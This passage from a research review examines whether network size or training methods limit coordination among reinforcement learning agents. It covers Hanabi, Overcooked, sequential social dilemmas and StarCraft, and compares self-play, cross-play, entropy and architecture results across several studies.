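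The formula also explains why making the policy greedy after training helps. At $\alpha = 1.2$, each player chooses action 3 about 44% of the time and the other two about 28% each, so the team averages only 0.69. But action 3 is still the most probable choice, and players who always take it score 1 with any partner. Even a very random policy can rank its actions correctly, and the greedy version depends only on that ranking. This is how Hanabi agents could train with a large entropy bonus and still score above 24.

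The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It assumes a table with a separate entry for every action in every possible history, which would be too large to store for Hanabi. It also assumes exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary noisy gradient estimates with finite steps. Forkel and colleagues haven't been able to fix a mistake in that part of the proof, so they now present the claim as a conjecture.

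The theorem also depends on the type of entropy bonus. PPO's bonus rewards randomness in each decision separately. The maximum-entropy objective, another common choice, also rewards a player for reaching situations where later choices will be random. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which raising this second bonus gives the players more reason to break the symmetry.

### Games where high entropy fails

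Agreement between runs doesn't help if they agree on a bad policy. In one toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off for Bob to see. She can also give up 3 points to reveal the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits and earns 1 point. Pairs who use the light can earn 10, but "on" might mean "cat" in one run and "dog" in another, and agents from those two runs would score −10 together. The best policy that doesn't depend on such a convention is to reveal the animal, which earns 7 points. Forkel and colleagues' agents learned this policy when the entropy coefficient was between 8.1 and 8.5.

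They then raised the penalty for revealing from 3 to 8. Revealing is still the best symmetric policy, with a return of 2, but high-entropy training no longer finds it. At a coefficient of 8.1, the formula above implies that a Bob who has seen the animal guesses correctly 71% of the time, quits 23% of the time and guesses wrongly 6% of the time, which earns the team about 6.7 points on average. After subtracting the penalty, revealing is worth about 3.7 to Alice when the penalty is 3 but −1.3 when it is 8, so with the larger penalty she does better to quit. She learns to quit because Bob is unreliable during training, and making both policies greedy afterwards doesn't make her reveal.

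Something similar may happen in Yokai. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy coefficient was too high for the agents to learn effectively. Forkel and colleagues suspect that no coordination is possible above Yokai's threshold, although other settings might work better.

The results in Overcooked were more like those in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 runs per coefficient in each kitchen for which they report this comparison most fully. As the coefficient rose, the gap between the greedy policies' self-play and cross-play scores closed. In some cases cross-play was still improving at a coefficient of 0.50, whereas the earlier Overcooked studies they cite used at most 0.1. These networks were much smaller than the Hanabi ones, with fully connected layers of 64 units, so the effect doesn't depend on a network width of 512 units.

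### What this means for network size

Network size can't explain the low cross-play scores at an entropy coefficient of 0.01, because a network of exactly the same size scored 24.45 in cross-play at 0.05. The low-entropy teams also played well in two-player self-play, where they scored 24.51. Since no team can average more than 25, their capacity gap and training gap together come to less than half a point. Each training run produced an excellent policy, but the policies relied on different conventions.

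Forkel and colleagues got much the same result when they varied a second setting, $\lambda$, in two-player Hanabi with the entropy coefficient fixed at 0.05. PPO judges actions partly from the rewards that followed and partly from the critic's estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to the critic's estimates.

| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
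| 0 | 22.45 | 20.09 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

The researchers suggest that cross-play scores are low in the second and third rows because an inaccurate critic may favour one colour over another for no good reason, and the actor then learns the same preference. In the last row, the agents remain compatible but play badly. The network hasn't changed, so their training gap is at least 9.5 points. A researcher who tried only $\lambda = 1$ might reasonably have thought the game was too hard for a network of this size.

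None of this shows how a network with 32 or 64 units would do in Hanabi. It might be unable to score 24 with any weights, or it might reach that score only by relying on arbitrary conventions. Greedy policies could also be harder for a small network to learn under high entropy. When partners act fairly randomly, the best action may be only slightly better than the next best, and a network with rough value estimates could rank them in the wrong order. Forkel and colleagues note that the entropy threshold itself may depend on the network.

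Their results also do not show whether a wider network would have closed the gap at a coefficient of 0.01. None of the Hanabi experiments described here varies the width of a reinforcement learner while holding its training settings fixed. Progress since 2019 does not settle the question either, because Forkel and colleagues' recurrent network was twice as wide as ACHA's but also used a different training algorithm and settings.

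### What the network can remember

The architecture did matter. Forkel and colleagues also trained networks with three feedforward layers of 512 units and no memory, which acted only on the latest observation. These needed a much higher entropy coefficient than the recurrent networks before separate runs became compatible. The researchers suggest that a player without a memory struggles to work out what its partner means, so the pair has to rely on very specialised conventions.

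This is a representational effect, but width doesn't explain it, because it was 512 in both cases. Memory is the most plausible reason for the difference, though the recurrent network had other advantages. An LSTM layer with 512 units and 512 inputs has about 2.1 million weights, eight times as many as a feedforward layer of the same width. The recurrent agents also used one network for both actor and critic, while the memoryless agents used separate networks.

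Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of Rainbow, which had almost no memory, learned nearly identical strategies, in which a rank hint typically meant that the newest card was playable. They speculate that a short memory leaves fewer strategies to choose from. This seems to contradict Forkel and colleagues' finding that memoryless runs are harder to make compatible. Bard and colleagues' other suggestion, that separate runs may in effect start learning from the same place, might resolve the conflict. Rainbow explores heavily at first and loses nearly every game, which pushes all of its value estimates towards zero. If that is right, the runs agree more because of Rainbow's training than because of its network.

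How the network combines information also affected scores with five players. Forkel and colleagues tried a second recurrent design, in which the LSTM layers receive only what everyone can see and separate layers process the cards in the other players' hands. With the same width and entropy coefficient, it scored 23.59 in five-player cross-play, against 21.27 for the standard design. With two players, the designs scored almost the same, at 24.46 and 24.45. The second design has extra layers, so its five-player advantage may be partly due to size. This result is the closest these experiments come to showing that a larger network helps agents cooperate with partners they didn't train with.

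### One policy network, three algorithms

Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, compared training algorithms on a much smaller policy network, with hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 units and about 43,000 weights. They used a simplified two-player Hanabi in which players can see their own cards. The only hint action gives a random hint to use up a token so that the players can discard. The players still have to manage the deck together, but they have nothing to tell each other. The experiment therefore doesn't test hint conventions, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the real game.

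Vanilla policy gradient makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic expected, without PPO's limit on the size of each change. Grooten and colleagues trained five runs with each method for about 2.5 billion steps. Vanilla policy gradient averaged 23.72 and got a perfect score in 44.5% of test games, while PPO averaged 20.66 with 13.5% perfect games. A simpler method with no critic averaged 19.09.

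The policy networks were identical, so all three methods could have scored at least as high as vanilla policy gradient did. PPO therefore had a training gap of at least 3 points, and the method without a critic had one of at least 4.6. If Grooten and colleagues had tried only PPO, its score of 20.66 could easily have looked like the limit of a small network.

PPO learned faster at first, but its five runs then levelled off at different scores. Grooten and colleagues hypothesize that its limit on policy changes trapped it in poor solutions, though they searched only a small range of settings. PPO also updated its policy five times on each batch of games, while the other methods updated once, which may also have mattered. The problem isn't general to PPO in Hanabi, since Forkel and colleagues reached 24.5 with it in the real game.

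### Describing the game in words

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained an agent, R3D2, that reads the position and each possible action as short texts. Hanabi programs usually encode the position as a string of bits and number the actions. R3D2 combines a small pretrained language model with an LSTM layer and learns by ordinary self-play. In the two-player game, its average score with R3D2 agents from other training runs (cross-play) was about the same as its self-play score. A standard agent with the usual encoding did well in self-play but much worse in cross-play.

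Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the text. Two positions that differ only by a swap of colours have very different bit encodings, but their text descriptions differ only in a few colour names. A network that treats similar texts similarly will therefore tend to treat the colours alike. An intermediate version, which read text but chose from a fixed list of numbered actions, did worse than R3D2 in cross-play, so describing the actions in text seems to matter too. R3D2 also differs from the standard agent in architecture and size, and each result comes from three runs. Still, it is another way to get compatible policies from self-play, and it doesn't rely on a high entropy coefficient.

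Before settling on R3D2's design, Sudhakar and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model BERT, with 66 million, 110 million and 340 million parameters, to copy an expert agent's moves. All three reached about the same game score, and the smallest averaged around 8.7. The amount of training data mattered far more. BERT scored about 1 when trained on 10% of the examples or less, improved sharply at 25%, and levelled off at about 9.

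A fivefold increase in size thus brought no improvement, but this is weak evidence about the networks that reinforcement learners use in Hanabi. The smallest BERT has over a thousand times as many parameters as Grooten and colleagues' policy network, so all three may have been far larger than necessary. They also learned from single positions, while the expert had a memory, and a larger model cannot recover a history it never receives. Most importantly, the expert's moves were fixed, so the models never had to adapt to a partner that was learning at the same time, which is what makes learning to cooperate different from ordinary learning.

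### Language models of different sizes

General-purpose language models are the largest networks researchers have tested in Hanabi, and most were not trained to play it with a partner. Sudhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game and scored 0. A later model, o3-mini, averaged 12.0 with the better of two prompts. LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored about 1 even after light fine-tuning on expert moves, well below the 66-million-parameter BERT.

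In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, from 4 billion to over 600 billion parameters, in games with two to five players. A team that lost all its lives kept the points it had earned, so scores were higher than they would have been under the published rules. Scores differed most clearly between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the rest. Given only basic information about the game, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and the others below 10. The best averaged between 15 and 18, although stronger models are now available.

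These results can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Even a single model's score can vary widely. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 in an earlier two-player test, but Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from it with a simple prompt.

Another experiment held model size fixed. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from about 4.8 to about 12.3. The model trained on recorded decisions by the stronger model o3, using another language model's ratings of the possible moves. Its new score was 4.2 points above GPT-4.1, the best of the models without reasoning, and about 3 points below o4-mini. Most of the original model's shortfall against these larger models therefore came from its training. The recorded games didn't change as the model learned, so it didn't have to adapt to a changing partner in this experiment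 either.

Language models don't seem to have the trouble that self-play agents have with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues mixed two models that had to keep track of the game themselves. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and mixed teams scored in between. In a five-player game, replacing one o4-mini with a Grok 3 Mini added about 1.7 points. Only one pair of models has been tested this way, but the result makes sense. Neither model learned Hanabi by playing with copies of itself, so neither could have developed a code that the other couldn't read.

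## What limits coordination in Overcooked?

Researchers have greatly improved coordination in Overcooked without enlarging the network, by changing how agents learn from bad outcomes, which situations they practise in and which partners they practise with. A new architecture also helped, but it is hard to say why. None of the experiments described here varies the width of the learning agent's network while holding its training fixed.

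### Self-play agents with human-like partners

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test whether agents trained in self-play could work with people. They recruited people online to play in pairs and collected 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They split each kitchen's games in half and trained a separate network on each half to copy the players' moves. One of these human models served as a training partner and the other, the "human proxy", as a test partner.

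Some agents trained by PPO in self-play, some in a population of three that learned together, and some with the human model. The self-play teams did very well over games of 400 timesteps. When paired with the human proxy, though, both the self-play and population agents struggled to match even a network that copied human moves. Agents that had trained with the human model did much better.

All of these agents had the same small network, with three convolutional layers of 25 filters (which apply the same weights at every position in the grid) and three fully connected layers of 32 units. As a reference, Carroll and colleagues also trained a PPO agent with this network directly on the human proxy. It scored far higher with the proxy than the self-play agents did. Because the network was the same, that part of the self-play agents' shortfall came from their training.

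Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, which has no policy network, in two kitchens. It computed a near-optimal joint plan and revised it after every step. The planner beat the self-play agents when paired with itself, but its score dropped sharply with the human proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would move optimally, when the proxy was much slower. An agent can therefore fail with human-like partners for reasons unrelated to network size.

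In most kitchens, agents trained with the human model from the start never learned to play well and relied on the model alone to earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting the agents in self-play and gradually switching them to the human model. This schedule led to a better policy with the same network.

The researchers then paired the agents with 60 people. Agents trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. This result is less certain than the simulation results. The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

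### Learning less from bad outcomes

An agent may stop passing onions across the counter because its partner hasn't yet learned to pick them up. This would be relative overgeneralisation, the problem that keeps ordinary learners from reaching the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent it by changing the update rule.

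Optimistic MAPPO modifies MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic. MAPPO's updates depend on each action's advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Optimistic MAPPO replaces $A$ with $\max(0, A)$, so a worse result than predicted no longer makes the action less likely. A milder version uses $\max(\eta A, A)$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives ordinary MAPPO.

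In the climbing game, with 25 rounds per episode, MAPPO earned 175, or 7 per round. Optimistic MAPPO earned 275, or 11 per round, the maximum. In six Overcooked kitchens, Optimistic MAPPO matched or beat every baseline. In the Random3 kitchen, the cooks have to move around a corridor without blocking each other. MAPPO's results there varied widely between runs, and a related method, HAPPO, always settled on having only one cook deliver soup. Optimistic MAPPO learned to keep both cooks circling, which sped up deliveries. Setting $\eta = 0.8$, which reduces the weight of bad outcomes by only a fifth, worked as well in Random3 as ignoring them completely.

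MAPPO and Optimistic MAPPO used the same settings, so a larger network can't explain Optimistic MAPPO's improvement. HAPPO used a separate network for each cook, while the other two methods shared one between the cooks, but HAPPO still performed poorly despite the extra weights.

It is less certain that relative overgeneralisation was the problem, because Zhao and colleagues only speculate that it was. They cite earlier work that ignored negative advantages to keep a single agent exploring for longer, so the gain in Overcooked might have little to do with partners. In both kitchens where the researchers varied the optimism of a neural-network version of hysteretic Q-learning, the most optimistic setting gave the highest value estimates and the worst scores. All of these results are scores with training partners, so they don't show whether optimism helps with unfamiliar ones.

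### Situations the agents never practised

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the human model's randomness explained their results. The model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to a wider range of situations, which might help even if the model were nothing like a person. One of their reasons for doubting this explanation was that the planner can plan from any situation and still did badly with the proxy.

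Gessler and colleagues later tested the effect of unfamiliar situations directly. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play, and ten more in self-play that began each game from a different situation. They collected these situations by pairing the second group's agents with one another and saving every tenth state of their games. Each agent then trained only with itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this process ten times during training. Both groups had the same network, with two fully connected layers of 64 units, and the same total amount of training.

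| Kitchen | Ordinary starts: self-play | Ordinary starts: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, there was hardly any gap between self-play and cross-play scores to begin with. In the other three, varied starts raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap in the original game. This fits Forced Coordination best, where the gap shrank by 87%, compared with 58% in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring. Cooks in Coordination Ring also need a shared convention, because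 they can go round clockwise or anticlockwise and will block each other if they choose different directions.

Coverage may not account for all of the improvement, either. The ten agents in the second group drew their starting states from a shared pool that their test partners had helped to fill. Although the agents never played together in training, the shared states may have led them to learn similar habits.

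In self-play on Coordination Ring, ordinary teams scored between 200 and 220, while some teams trained with varied starts scored around 300. The network is therefore large enough to represent a policy worth about 300 points, and the ordinary teams had a training gap of at least 80 points, or four soups.

Raising the entropy coefficient also narrows the cross-play gap in Overcooked, perhaps partly because agents that act more randomly encounter more varied situations.

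Good cross-play scores don't guarantee that agents can work with people. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll's team had published, the agents got stuck even in Cramped Room if a person left plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up. The planner's failure points to a separate problem. An agent that can act in any situation can still be wrong about what its partner will do.

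### Partners of different skill

Training with varied partners could help with both problems. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to play with all of them. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.

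The researchers also tried leaving out the earlier versions and mixing the partners' architectures. In the mixed groups, half of the partners had networks 16 units wide and half had 256, and half of the partners at each width had a memory. The table shows how many soups the new agent and its test partner delivered in 540 timesteps, averaged over five kitchens.

| Training partners | With human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
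|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three versions, mixed architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Final versions, mixed architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including the earlier versions more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Mixing architectures helped only when the earlier versions were missing, probably because different networks learn to play differently. The experiment varied only the partners' network width. The new agent had 256 units throughout, so the result isn't evidence that wider networks cooperate better. Strouse and colleagues trained partners at both widths, and comparing those partners' self-play scores would provide some evidence about the effect of network size, but the published results pool them.

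The number of partners mattered less than their range of skill. A learner trained with three versions each of four agents scored 8.4 with the human proxy, while one trained with only the final versions of 32 agents scored 4.7. With three versions of each agent, the score rose to 10.6 with 32 agents but only to 10.8 with 128. The extra agents may have added little variety, or the learner's network may have been too small to benefit from them, since playing well with many different partners might take a more complex policy than playing well with one. We can't tell, because nobody has varied the learner's width and the number of partners together.

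Some of the benefit may again come from coverage. An untrained partner wanders, blocks the way and leaves objects in odd places, so an agent that trains with it has to cope with unusual situations.

The results also held with people. When 114 people each played with agents from every training method, they delivered the most soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents. These agents were trained without human data, yet they did better than agents trained with a model of human play, both with people and with the human proxy. All the methods used the same learning algorithm and architecture and differed only in the training partners.

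Strouse and colleagues point out that someone still has to assemble the partners by hand. An alternative is to train partners to look for the agent's weaknesses, but a partner rewarded for lowering the team's score can refuse to cook, and no agent can learn to do well with it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* by requiring each partner to be the best possible teammate for at least one policy. The partner can then expose a real weakness but can't sabotage the game. This remedy also changes the partners, and Lauffer, Shah and colleagues report that it produced more robust agents in several popular cooperative games.

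### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that a single agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, which could help agents trained by self-play work better with people.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) gives limited evidence on what limits coordination in Overcooked. It compares choosing practice kitchens based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, with choosing them based on the return itself. With both training methods tested, using return led to better scores with a human proxy in all five test kitchens. So the choice of practice kitchens matters, but this comparison doesn't show how much agents gain from training in many kitchens instead of one.

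### Kitchens with hidden information

Covering more situations works less well when the cooks need to communicate. In Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the tiles within two cells of it. The required recipe can change after each delivery, one cook may be unable to see it, and a wrong soup costs 20 points. The researchers designed three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

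- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner.
- In Test-Time Protocol, the cooks learn whether each delivery was right, so they could work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, a cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Teams trained in ordinary self-play scored about 145 or more with their own partners in every kitchen, but far lower in cross-play. The table compares their cross-play scores with those of other methods.

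| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, harder | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, harder | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, harder | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

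Scores varied so much between pairings that the smaller differences mean little. Varied starts helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but not enough elsewhere. Recordings of the games show that this was because self-play agents had invented private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play scores in four of the six kitchens, but its agents did much worse with their own partners than self-play agents did. Gessler and colleagues used only eight agents to create its training partners and suspect that more would help.

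All four methods used networks of the same size. The high self-play scores show that these networks can represent a good policy for a familiar partner. But no method produced an agent that was good at working out a code with a stranger during the game, so we don't know whether a network of this size can represent a policy for that.

### What a new architecture changed

Even familiar partners did badly in OvercookedV2 at first. Gessler and colleagues began with networks similar to Carroll's, but these failed to learn good policies in the new kitchens. Agents had trouble following the changing recipe even when they could see the whole kitchen. Adding three layers of 1×1 convolutions at the start of the network significantly improved performance. The researchers also added a recurrent layer so that a cook could remember the recipe after walking away from the display.

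A 1×1 convolution processes one tile at a time. The game represents each tile as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, for things like whether the tile holds a pot and how many onions are in the pot. The new layers reduce this list to eight numbers, using the same weights for every tile. Later layers combine the tiles.

Two explanations fit the improvement. The extra layers may add representational capacity by computing useful features that the older network could not, such as a single number that identifies a plated soup made of three onions. Or the older network may have been able to compute much the same features but had more difficulty learning them. Its first layer processed blocks of 5×5 tiles with separate weights for each of the 25 positions, so it had to learn to recognize a plated soup separately at each position, with few examples of each. A 1×1 layer learns this once and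 applies it everywhere, which would make training easier.

The improvement might not depend on having more weights. Describing a tile in a game with two ingredients takes roughly 34 numbers. With that input size, the convolutional layers have about 45,600 weights in the researchers' network for the original game and about 36,700 in the new network, even though the new network has three more of these layers. The new network is larger overall because it also has a recurrent layer and wider fully connected layers, with 128 units instead of 64. Gessler and colleagues don't give separate scores for each change, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They say that more complex architectures brought no substantial further improvement.

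Architecture can also affect which policy training finds, independently of network size. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared architectures on a different coordination task. Sometimes an action has an obvious connection to what a player sees, like holding up three fingers to ask for three objects. Networks that used attention to process descriptions of the actions and observations together were better at finding such connections, which made intuitive policies easier to find. Agents with these networks could coordinate with people without having trained on human data.

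Comparing studies gives no sign that a wider network solves the problem of unfamiliar partners. Carroll's self-play agents had fully connected layers of 32 units and no memory. The self-play agents of Strouse and colleagues had 256 units and a memory, yet they scored lowest with human partners among the main methods in that study. This isn't a controlled test of width, because the two studies also used different learning algorithms and gave their agents different views of the kitchen.

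## What happened when researchers varied network size in other multi-agent tasks?

This section describes four comparisons of learning agents with different network sizes in tasks other than Hanabi and Overcooked. Size made a difference in all four, but larger networks didn't always bring more cooperation. We can be confident that the smaller network was large enough in only one of the four, because its agents' policy is simple enough to write out by hand.

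### Larger networks that cooperate less

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two grid games for two players. In Gathering, each player earns 1 point for every apple it collects, and apples grow back after a while. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a set time, which earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

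In Gathering and Wolfpack, each player has its own reward and can gain at the other's expense, which makes the games social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often players fired the beam in Gathering and how often wolves caught the prey alone in Wolfpack. Each player learned independently by Q-learning with its own neural network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units by default.

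Leibo and colleagues then compared two network sizes. Players with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to the larger network being able to learn more complex behaviour. They consider defection the more complex behaviour in Gathering, because a player has to aim at a moving rival but can collect apples while mostly ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, they think cooperation is more complex, since the wolves have to meet and hunt together, or one has to find the prey and wait for the other.

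This explains both results, but not why the smaller network fell short. The paper argues that defection in Gathering "requires a larger network size to learn". That could mean the smaller network can't represent a well-aimed policy, or only that Q-learning rarely finds one. Elsewhere, the paper describes the simpler behaviours as "easier to learn", which fits either reading.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the default network could represent both aggression and cooperative hunting. When apples were scarce, players learned to be aggressive. Leibo and colleagues paired these players with peaceful ones trained where apples were plentiful. In most of the settings that turned out to be social dilemmas, an aggressive player earned more against a peaceful one than each player earned when both were peaceful, so the aggressive players aimed well enough to benefit. Wolves also learned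 to hunt together when the reward for doing so was high. If these players had the default 32 units per layer, that is enough for useful versions of both behaviours. Players with larger networks might still aim better, which would make aggression advantageous in more settings.

Even with the network unchanged, each player defected less in both games when it learned from a store of its last million experiences instead of its last 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps players dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, and gives wolves more chance to learn to hunt together.

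The capacity gap and the training gap are hard to apply to these games because both measure how much return a team loses. A player that learns to shoot its rival may earn a high reward even if the two players collect less in total. In Gathering, the larger network may have made cooperation fail by making each player a better learner.

### Sixty-four units for a policy that needs three

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* compares networks with 64 and 128 units, also in a social dilemma but with much simpler policies. Five agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds per episode. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better still by defecting. After every round, the agents decide whether to punish. Each agent has one Q-learning network for playing and another for punishing, both with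 a single hidden layer.

With direct punishment, agents can punish only the partner they have just played. Both networks then have only two inputs, the latest actions of the two players. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. There are four possible combinations, and the formula

$$Q(x_1,x_2) = a + b\,x_1 + c\,x_2 + d\,\max(0,\; x_1+x_2-1)$$

can give them any four values, with a suitable choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A network needs only three rectified linear units to compute this, and the same three units serve for both of an agent's possible actions. It might need one or two more if the first round, which has no previous actions, has a special code of its own.

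Sixty-four units were therefore far more than enough to express every policy that the wider network could, so the wider network's more consistent results must have come from training. Some populations also had a third network that chose partners from the five agents' reputations, which is a harder function to represent. But results were also less consistent at 64 units in populations without partner selection, which lacked this network.

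Runs of the same width differ only in their training, so the smaller spread at 128 units suggests that training was more reliable at that width. It was not necessarily better on average, since runs that all ended in defection would also give consistent results. In other tasks, extra capacity could also reduce the spread by bringing every run close to the maximum score.

We don't know why training was less reliable at 64 units, but population dynamics may have contributed. Under direct punishment without partner selection, even the 128-unit agents went through mild cycles in which cooperation rose and then more agents began to free-ride. Larger cycles at 64 units would widen the spread of results, but so would a few runs that settled on defection.

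Tuning is another possible explanation. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the amount of exploration, but the listed ranges don't include network width. If they chose the settings with 128-unit networks, those settings may have suited the 64-unit networks less well. The playing network's learning rate was 0.1, the highest of the three values tried, and a rate that high could easily suit one width better than another.

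Width also mattered much less than the rewards. An agent loses 10 points when it punishes another, and in the main experiments it got 12 back if the other agent had defected. When the researchers reduced the 12 points to 7, so that punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3, every population ended in defection. The networks could still represent a policy of always cooperating, but the agents no longer learned to punish defectors, so they had little reason to cooperate.

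### Wider networks in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, all the agents share a reward, so the capacity gap and training gap apply directly. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used these battles to test QMIX, the method that combines the agents' values through a mixing network. (This isn't the group that developed Other-Play.)

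One of the hardest maps is 3s5z_vs_3s6z, in which three Stalkers and five Zealots have to beat three Stalkers and six Zealots. Hu and colleagues report that widening QMIX's layers from 64 to 256 units gave an "18% increase in win rate" there.

The 18% figure almost certainly means 18 percentage points. QMIX won 75% of its battles on this map with one general group of settings and the original agent networks, and 93% with 256 units and settings tuned to the map. A relative increase of 18% would have raised the win rate to only 88.5%. If the figure does come from these two results, part of the gain may come from the tuning, which could have changed other settings as well as the width.

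The same results show how much training mattered at the original network width. The table gives the median win rate over five runs for each of the benchmark's five "super hard" maps.

| Map | Original training settings | Improved general settings, same agent networks | Settings tuned to each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 93% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 75% | 93% (256 units) |
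| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The improved settings included a different optimiser (Adam instead of RMSProp), learning targets based on rewards from several steps instead of one, and a slower reduction in exploration. The mixing network kept its original size. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, these changes added 72 points, compared with the 18 associated with widening. On corridor, they took QMIX from losing every battle to winning them all, so the original network was large enough there.

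Exploration alone could matter as much as width. Hu and colleagues had the agents gradually reduce their random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, which raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 23%, presumably also percentage points. The win rate was probably below 75% before the change, since a 23-point gain from 75% would exceed the best result the paper reports for the map. Extending the period to a million steps made training collapse.

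The last 18 points are harder to explain. Hu and colleagues found that widening the agents' recurrent layers helped more than widening the mixing network. The mixing network, like a critic, is used only during training, so widening it can help only by improving training. The recurrent layers are part of the policy, and widening them lets an agent remember more of the battle and respond to it in more complicated ways.

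The gain from wider recurrent layers is the best candidate for a real capacity gap in these four studies. It could still be a training effect, because a layer four times as wide, with inputs four times as wide, has about 16 times as many weights, which changes how it learns as well as what it can represent. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether a 64-unit network could win 93% of these battles with better weights.

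In one experiment, researchers changed what a network could express without changing its size. They used QMIX's mixing network as the critic in an actor-critic method called RIIT. Because a critic doesn't choose actions, RIIT doesn't need QMIX's restriction to non-negative mixing weights. Removing this restriction lets the critic represent more functions with the same number of weights.

RIIT did significantly worse without the restriction in StarCraft and in a predator-prey task. Hu and colleagues argue that the restriction suits tasks like these and makes the search easier by halving the range of each weight. Whatever the exact reason, the more expressive critic was harder to train. The extra functions it could represent were of little use in these tasks, and they gave training a larger set to search.

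Comparing QMIX with its successors gives a similar result. Several later methods relax QMIX's restriction so that they can represent more joint values. After Hu and colleagues tuned all the methods in the same way, QMIX won 75% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, QPLEX won 68%, and Weighted QMIX won 56%. QPLEX did worse than QMIX even though it is more expressive and its mixing network was nearly four times as large. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

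### Larger networks without a changing partner

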